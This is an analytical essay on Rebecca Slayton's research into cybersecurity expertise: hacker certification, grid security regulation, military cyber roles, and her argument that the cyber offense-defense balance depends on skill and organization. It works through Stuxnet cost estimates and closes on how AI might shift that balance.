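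The ethical hacker certificate reflected the opposite attitude to hackers. Intense School, founded by two brothers and their cousin in 1997, found the existing certifying body difficult to work with, so it developed its own certificate with help from hackers who had military experience. Another organization, EC-Council, was offering a "Certified Ethical Hacker" credential by 2003. It approved other companies' courses and exams rather than building schools, and by 2007 people could take the course in more than 60 countries.

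In 2003, a *Forbes* reporter took a course at a Comfort Inn outside Washington with classmates from the Army, the Air Force, Microsoft and government contractors. She described the instructor, a Canadian military veteran, as a jovial drill sergeant. Such "boot camps" borrowed from hacker life as well as from the military, with all-night sessions and plenty of junk food.

Slayton concluded that the certificate came from entrepreneurs who had found a niche in a growing market. The usual theory of professions would lead one to expect practitioners to create it so that they could control who entered their field. But organizations had been paying people to test their security by breaking in since at least the mid-1960s, and these testers did not create the certificate. The training companies sold it to any professional who might benefit from learning to "think like a hacker", not mainly to the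 testers. No government agency ever required it in the way that doctors need a license, so it gave its holders no monopoly. A few years later she described security certification in general to Markoff as "a huge business".

Many hackers had little respect for the certificate. Peiter Zatko, known as "Mudge", said the courses taught basic, well-known material and that holding the title did not mean someone had a strong grasp of security. One certificate holder advised others to "be practical, not certified". The schools' courses were more convincing if real hackers taught them, but when Intense School brought in Kevin Mitnick, who was notorious for breaking into corporate networks, some customers threatened to leave, and the school stopped working with him.

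Slayton's case is strong for this certificate but weaker for certification as a whole. Murray and the auditors were trying to distinguish professionals from amateurs, as the theory of professions predicts, even if their exam later became a good business. The credential's terms also provide evidence for and against her case. ANSI's *Certified Ethical Hacker (CEH) Certification*, a fact sheet from the American standards body, lists an exam price as low as $300 for people who have taken an authorized course and $1,050 for those who have not, which encourages people to buy the course. But it also records that EC-Council meets an international standard for organizations that certify people. A certificate can make money for its sellers and still give employers some useful information, though a company hiring someone to test its defenses would learn more by watching the candidate do it.

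### Who becomes an expert on the power grid

Slayton was interested in the power grid before she came to Cornell. In 2013 she published an article on the "smart" grid, which uses digital technology to manage electricity, and on the difficulty of making it efficient, secure and green at the same time. Her next study of the grid, *Beyond regulatory capture* (2017), dealt with the standards that are supposed to protect the American power supply from cyberattack.

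The risks of complex industries fall on the public and may lie far in the future, so companies tend to neglect them. But often only the companies have the knowledge regulators need to write good rules. When the resulting rules serve the industry, scholars call it regulatory capture. Most studies of capture treat expertise as existing before the politics starts and as something that could in principle be neutral, so the regulator's task is to obtain it without being corrupted.

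Slayton and her co-author argued that people create expertise in the course of regulating. For example, a control engineer who has spent a career keeping the power on may have to agree on a rule with a computer specialist who wants to shut down a machine to install a security fix. Each knows something the other does not, and they have different ideas of what a safe system is. Neither begins as an expert on power plant cybersecurity. They become experts, if at all, by working out the rule, and their compromise shapes what later specialists learn. Slayton and her co-author therefore asked regulators to pay attention to how people with different knowledge and ways of working negotiate with each other, as well as to whether an industry has too much influence.

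This correction is useful, but capture is no less of a concern. If a company helps decide what counts as knowledge about its own risks, its influence may be harder to detect than if it had lobbied for a weaker rule.

### Cyber warriors and maintenance workers

Slayton studied the US military as a case in which some experts rose in status and others with similar skills did not. US Cyber Command became a top-level combatant command in May 2018, and at the ceremony a senior official spoke of cyber weapons, shields and warriors. In *What Is a Cyber Warrior?*, Slayton asked why some people who worked at desks had come to count as warriors.

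Military doctrine divides cyber operations into three missions. Offensive operations attack an adversary's networks, defensive operations deal with intruders who have already broken in, and a third mission keeps the Defense Department's own networks running and secure by installing software fixes, managing passwords and training users. Doctrine does not rank the missions, but Slayton found that people in the first two tend to have more prestige and better opportunities. Their work began in signals intelligence units and is directed against an enemy, so commanders could easily see it as fighting. Maintenance belonged mostly to communications units, which the services had long regarded as support. In the early 1990s the Air Force cut its communications command from more than 54,000 people to fewer than 8,000 by putting most of them under the units they served.

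Keeping every machine up to date leaves intruders far fewer ways in, and the maintenance workers who do this have tried to improve their standing. Their headquarters describes its mission as "Fight the DODIN" (the abbreviation for the department's network). Slayton took no position on whether their work is really warfighting, but she argued that the military undervalues it and is less secure as a result.

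Her account of how the attackers and defenders gained status also supports her central argument. Military leaders who wanted more attention for computer operations ran exercises that showed how much damage an intrusion could do. They also collected figures on break-ins that might otherwise have gone unnoticed, whereas a network administrator who prevents a break-in has no such evidence to show.

Slayton also argued that the Defense Department's own innovation had created much of the maintenance work it then undervalued, rejecting the common story that the military was simply responding to outside threats and new technology. The department had itself pushed for computer networks because they promised efficiency and an advantage in war. Its many separate offices then bought and connected their own systems, often with staff who had little or no security training. By the turn of the millennium,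 the Navy had 28 commands running computer systems independently.

*Cultural Change in Military Organizations* (2025) builds on this study, citing Slayton's argument that the military's warrior culture puts fighting ahead of cybersecurity. It examines why the Army created a separate branch for cyber personnel in 2014 instead of putting them in an existing one, as it usually does with new technology. The article credits a small group of officers who worked from below, with help from a few sympathetic senior leaders, to bring some hacker culture into the Army. They got their branch, but its culture remained poorly integrated with the rest of the Army. This is a problem under Slayton's definition of expertise, because a separate branch can give cyber specialists a career and higher status, but they also need the trust of the infantry officers who are supposed to rely on them.

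### *Shadowing Cybersecurity*

Slayton has been bringing this research together in a second book, *Shadowing Cybersecurity*. She had planned to work on it during a 2022-23 fellowship at Stanford's Center for Advanced Study in the Behavioral Sciences. She told Markoff that she did some of this, but spent much of her time on the related question of what people in different disciplines mean by a "vulnerability". She was also thinking of organizing the book around the moments when the politics of cybersecurity changed.

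The book's emphasis has shifted. An older biography at CISAC describes it as a study of innovation and repair, which is also the theme of her work on response teams. The later one focuses more on conflict and on how companies, governments and other organizations have produced different and sometimes incompatible ways of being a security expert. According to the podcast's introduction in 2023, the book would be out soon, but CISAC still listed it as a current project in April 2026.

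## Whether cyberattack is easier than defense

Slayton's article *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?* (*International Security*, winter 2016/17) argues that people can judge whether attackers or defenders have the advantage only in a particular contest between particular opponents, not in cyberspace as a whole. It challenges the view, held by most scholars and policymakers who write about the subject, that cyberspace favors the attacker. Many of them use that view to argue that governments should put offensive operations first.

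### The case for the attacker

An attacker picks the time and the method, while a defender has to be ready for every method all the time. Bruce Schneier (2017), in *Attack vs. Defense in Nation-State Cyber Operations*, gave this and the complexity of modern networks as the two main reasons he regularly says that attack is easier than defense on the internet.

Slayton set out the argument from complexity in a policy brief, *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense* (2017). Imagine that flaws lie scattered at random through a computer system and that both sides are hunting for them, the attacker to exploit them and the defender to fix them. Suppose the defender has a chance p of reaching any given flaw first. If the system has n flaws and each race is independent of the others, the chance P that the defender wins all of them is

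P = pⁿ

Even a defender with a 99 percent chance of fixing each flaw in time has only a 37 percent chance of fixing all of 100 flaws in time. With 500 flaws, the chance is below 1 percent. Bigger and more complex systems have more flaws, so the attacker's chances improve as software grows.

Slayton accepted that complexity helps attackers in this way, but pointed out that organizations influence both numbers. A software company lowers n by checking for common errors before releasing a product. A defender raises p by scanning for flaws continually and installing fixes promptly, and it has complete access to its own system, which the attacker lacks. She concluded that attackers had succeeded mainly because defenders managed their systems badly and attackers had simpler goals.

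The race also covers only the first step, since an attacker who has found a way in may still be far from achieving anything. Schneier took this point from her article. He still thought attack was easier on the internet in general, but he agreed that attack and defense are more evenly matched between governments.

### What people mean by an advantage

Slayton said on Human Centered that she took up the question because people were using the same words for different things and talking past each other. Scholars of international relations have traditionally meant that attacking costs less than defending. The computer scientists she talked to meant that an attacker who tries hard enough will get in. Others meant that whoever moves first gains an advantage. She found this meaning in a 2006 US Air Force presentation, which she cited in *Author's Response to Article Review 83* (2017).

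One of these claims can be true while another is false. A burglar may be able to open any safe, given enough time, and still spend more on the job than the owner spent on the safe. If determined attackers always get in, an organization should prepare for break-ins, but that does not mean a dollar goes further on offense than on defense. The confusion has lasted, and an essay published some years later by the Cato Institute criticized scholars for never settling how to measure the balance. It also found no evidence that offense was the best course.

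Slayton's own definition compares what each side gains after paying its costs:

attacker: V_A − C_A

defender: V_D − C_D

Here V is the value a side places on its operation and C is what the operation costs. The attacker has the advantage if the first result is larger. Both results depend on who is fighting and over what, so the same attacker might have an advantage over a badly run company but not over a well-run one. Austin Long (2017) similarly argued that the relative ease of offense and defense varies with the target.

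A drawback of the definition is that, because it counts value, a side can have the "advantage" just by caring more about the outcome, even if its task is harder. Counting value helps predict whether a government will attack, but whether attack is easier, in the ordinary sense, depends only on the costs.

Slayton argued that those costs depend more on skill and organization than on technology. She explained on Human Centered that most of the cost of a missile force is in production, because a factory has to build every missile and radar. Software costs almost nothing to copy, so nearly all the expense is research and development, which means paying skilled people. A more skilled team, whether attacking or defending, can reach the same goal with fewer resources.

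Costs also rise with the complexity of the goal. Defense is usually more complex than attack, but physical sabotage can be an exception. To damage machinery in a particular way, an attacker has to understand both the machinery and the computers that run it. Engineers often share this knowledge without writing it down, so an attacker can't steal it by breaking into a network. Slayton noted that collecting it takes human spies, who are expensive and run serious risks.

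### Stuxnet in dollars

Her main example was Stuxnet, the malicious software that sabotaged the centrifuges used to enrich uranium at Iran's Natanz plant. Security researchers discovered it in 2010, and it is usually attributed to the United States and Israel. Slayton said on Human Centered that she began adding up the costs "almost as a joke", expecting only to show how hard it is to put a standard price on skilled labor.

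Slayton found that the attackers had probably spent hundreds of millions of dollars and Iran only tens of millions. The attackers' main expense was intelligence, such as the settings that controlled pressure in the centrifuges. She estimated the value of the outcome from what the governments had been willing to give up, including revenue lost through sanctions, and put the value of Iran's nuclear program at about $10 billion a year to each side.

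Taking $300 million and $30 million as round numbers within her ranges, and one year's value, the formula gives:

attackers: $10,000 million − $300 million = $9,700 million

Iran: $10,000 million − $30 million = $9,970 million

Iran comes out ahead by less than 3 percent, and a slightly different guess about what either side wanted would reverse the result. The costs are small compared with the value of what each side wanted. Slayton concluded that leaders were probably not thinking much about costs. Her policy brief warned against complacency about power plants and factories for the same reason, since a determined enemy may be willing to pay for an attack on them even if it is expensive.

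This calculation overstates the attackers' gain, because it counts the whole value of stopping the program for a year. According to Slayton's brief, Stuxnet set the program back by less than three months. At $10 billion a year, that delay was worth at most $2.5 billion, which is still several times what the attackers spent. But she also thought that Stuxnet had probably made Iran more determined to enrich uranium and had spurred it to develop its own cyber operations. The figures don't include the cost of these effects to the United States and Israel.

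In 2017 Slayton called her numbers order-of-magnitude estimates and said she had done the analysis largely to demonstrate the uncertainties. On Human Centered in 2023 she called them "very, very fuzzy" and hoped people would not take them too seriously.

### A study with the opposite answer

In an earlier master's thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School, *Offense-defense balance in cyberspace*, Patrick Malone (2012) calculated that Iran spent about seven dollars on defense for each dollar the Stuxnet attackers spent. His figure for Iran, $34.3 million, is close to Slayton's, but they disagree about the attackers' costs, which he put at only $4.7 million.

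Malone assumed a team of ten people working for four years at average US government salaries for information security, which came to $3.5 million. He added $20,000 for a centrifuge to test the software on and $242,000 for computing, then another 25 percent for secrecy. His estimate covers little more than a programming team. He knew that the attackers had carried out extensive reconnaissance but did not list it as a separate cost, whereas Slayton considered intelligence the largest expense.

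Malone's figure for Iran is also indirect. He averaged three rough estimates of Iran's nuclear budget, which gave $440 million, and assumed that Iran spent 7.8 percent of it on security, the same share as the US nuclear weapons agency. That share includes both physical protection and computer security. He counted both because both mattered at Natanz, which was cut off from the internet.

The result depends on this choice. The American agency spent only $25.3 million, about 0.25 percent of its budget, on information security. If Malone had used that share, Iran's cost would have been about $1.1 million, and the attackers would have spent about four dollars for each dollar Iran spent. He acknowledged that his data were very rough, that the real budget for the attack was secret, and that the true ratio might not be one to seven.

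Later reporting put the attackers' costs much higher. Dark Reading's *US, Israel Used Dutch Spy to Launch Stuxnet Malware Against Iran* (2024) cited a finding by the Dutch newspaper *de Volkskrant* that Stuxnet cost $1 billion to develop, though the security blogger Graham Cluley doubted the figure in *Stuxnet*. The estimates range from under $5 million to $1 billion, which is too wide to calculate a precise ratio of the attackers' costs to Iran's. But most of what Malone left out would add to the attackers' costs, so Slayton is probably right that they spent more than Iran did.

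Malone's other case, the 2007 attack on Estonia, fits Slayton's theory better than his Stuxnet figures do. Attackers overwhelmed the websites of Estonia's government, banks and newspapers with traffic. Malone estimated that this cost them about $72,000, against $30.5 million in Estonian security spending. The ratio of 1 to 424 is inflated, because the defenders' budgets also paid for protection against every other threat. Still, the attackers surely spent less than the defenders. Slayton would expect this, because knocking a website offline is far simpler than secretly breaking a centrifuge.

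### Valeriano's review and Slayton's reply

Brandon Valeriano (2017), who held a chair at the Marine Corps University, reviewed the article for H-Diplo in *Offending and Defending in Cyberspace*. He agreed that serious offensive operations are difficult and costly, and urged other scholars to follow Slayton in estimating both sides' spending. But he thought offense-defense theory was a poor foundation. He wrote that earlier research had rejected it on the evidence and that it is hard to tell an offensive weapon from a defensive one. He also called Stuxnet a likely outlier and said that Slayton had not followed up on skill, which he considered the key variable.

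Slayton replied two weeks later that Valeriano's criticisms were unfounded. She was right on several points. She had based her theory on skills rather than weapons, and had spent more than a quarter of a long article on them. Valeriano had also quoted her as saying that leaders were "unlikely to focus on costs", then asked what they did focus on. She had already answered this in the rest of the sentence, where she wrote that they valued Iran's nuclear program far more than the cost of either side's operation.

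Her defense of using Stuxnet as a case is only partly convincing. She argued that scholars study events such as the Cuban missile crisis and Chernobyl because they are important, whether or not they are typical. Many governments want to cause physical damage through computers, and Russia had already caused blackouts in Ukraine in 2015 and 2016. This is a good reason to study Stuxnet, and a single case can refute the claim that attack is always cheaper. But in her policy brief she went further and wrote that physical effects are "often" more expensive to achieve than to prevent, which one case cannot show.

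Slayton and Valeriano differed most over what evidence researchers can get. Valeriano thought enough breaches become public for scholars to build useful databases, and that war games could help estimate an operation's chance of success. Slayton doubted that precise probabilities were possible. Every computer system has its own arbitrary complexity, as she had argued about missile defense, so success against one system is weak evidence about the next. Companies and governments hide breaches, and intruders rarely reveal their failed attempts, which are part of the cost of getting in.

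In March 2015 Slayton asked an organizer of the NSA's Cyber Defense Exercise how many attempts a successful break-in took. The organizer replied that nobody collected this information because recording each attempt would distract the participants, and that the exercise was too artificial to provide good data anyway.

Slayton has the better argument about costs, since attackers hold most of the evidence and have little reason to share it. Valeriano's databases are more promising for studying how often governments get what they want from a cyberattack. Both scholars thought research should focus on such political results.

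### Whether beliefs matter more than facts

The argument continued in January 2018 in *Roundtable 10-6* by Nye, Kollars and colleagues (2018), an H-Diplo discussion of Ben Buchanan's book *The Cybersecurity Dilemma*. Buchanan argued that governments break into each other's networks partly to protect themselves, but that the target cannot easily tell a defensive intrusion from preparation for an attack, so each side's precautions frighten the other.

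Slayton, one of the book's reviewers, objected that it accepted that attackers have the advantage even though it described in detail how hard intrusions are. According to the book, most successful intrusions use known flaws that the defender could in principle have fixed, which supports her view that bad management is to blame. She added that officials who say attackers have the advantage are often asking for more money and authority, and that security companies profit from anxiety about intrusions.

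Buchanan denied claiming that attackers have a general advantage, and agreed that the balance makes more sense between specific opponents. But he argued that scholars' views on it hardly matter, because policymakers' beliefs are what lead to escalation. Slayton had already accepted that beliefs create the dilemma. They still differed, mostly in emphasis. Buchanan took the belief that attackers have the advantage as given and traced its effects, while Slayton wanted to know who promotes it and whether it is true.

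She also raised a point from the political scientist Erik Gartzke that complicates both positions. If an attacking army depends more on communications and computer networks than a defending army does, easy cyberattacks would help the invaded country. An advantage for attackers in cyberspace could therefore make conventional war less tempting.

In her policy brief, Slayton advised governments to focus on defensive operations. She warned that offensive ones increase distrust, and that an agency that stockpiles software flaws leaves its own country's systems exposed to them. Because attackers and defenders need similar skills, she argued, a military can stay ready for offense by practicing on its own systems. Her analysis of Stuxnet suggests that this has a limit, because practice at home cannot teach hackers how a particular foreign plant works, and that knowledge was the expensive part of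 the attack.

By 2023 she was less worried about escalation. She said on Human Centered that there was little evidence so far that cyber operations had been very destabilizing. The main danger she saw was accidental harm, as when a US-led operation aimed at a target abroad knocked out a group of servers in Texas and affected American civilians.

### What cheaper skill would change

If skilled labor is the main cost on both sides, AI could change the balance between attack and defense by doing some of that labor. Slayton does not appear to have published a view on this. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, expects AI to affect the balance more directly in cyberspace than in other domains, because AI is a digital technology.

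Slayton's formula suggests that cheaper labor would matter least in a contest like Stuxnet. Halving both sides' costs in the example above would give the attackers $9,850 million and Iran $9,985 million, almost the same balance as before. The main effect would be to let governments without many experts attempt such an operation.

Cheaper labor matters more when there is less to gain from an attack. A criminal who expects to make $10,000 from a company will not spend $15,000 breaking in, but may do so if the cost falls to $5,000. Many organizations have probably escaped attack because they were not worth the effort, and they may lose that protection as labor gets cheaper.

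*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) is about organizations that are badly placed for this change. These "trailing-edge organizations" depend on old software, have too few security staff and struggle to follow good practice. Optimists hope that AI will let defenders prove mathematically that all their software obeys its rules. According to the paper, this may come true for some well-equipped companies but is unrealistic for most.

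This supports Slayton's emphasis on management, but it is not reassuring. AI can supply skill more easily than it can supply a well-run organization. Even if a program finds a flaw and writes the fix, someone may still have to approve the change and take a machine out of service. Attackers face fewer of these obstacles because they don't need to keep their victim's business running.

Lennart Maschmeyer reached a more hopeful conclusion in *Deception and Detection* (2026), published in the same journal as Slayton's article. He argued that defenders have more to gain from automation than attackers, because attackers need creative deception, which AI models struggle with, while defenders need to recognize patterns, which models do very well. He expects states that invest in automated defense to gain a growing advantage over those that automate offense.

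The claim about deception is the weaker half of this argument because it depends on a limitation that better models may not have. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, a podcast episode from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes increasingly capable models that discover vulnerabilities, navigate complex systems and speed up sophisticated operations. Its guest, the former Defense Department official Carol Kuntz, argued that powerful models alone will not be enough for defenders. The claim about pattern recognition is safer, but pattern recognition helps only organizations that can act on what their software detects.

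Maschmeyer's conclusion and the warning about trailing-edge organizations can both be right, because they concern different defenders. The same technology may help a government with a large security budget and hurt a small company with old software. On Slayton's view, there is no reason to expect the same answer for both.

*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance and the Character* (2025) cites Slayton and reports that scholars lean toward the view that offense has the advantage but have reached no consensus. It takes no position itself and examines only how AI might shift the balance from where it is now, a more manageable question because it does not require agreement on who is ahead. CNAS's *Tipping the Scales* (2025), by Caleb Withers, also examines how advances in AI could disrupt the current balance, and recommends strengthening defenses in preparation.

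Measuring any shift will be difficult. In an interview with Withers for Lawfare, Kevin Frazier cited estimates of the cost of cybercrime in 2025 that ranged from $1.5 trillion to $10 trillion. Even a precise figure would cover only the victims' losses. To apply Slayton's formula, researchers would also need to know how much the attackers and defenders spent.
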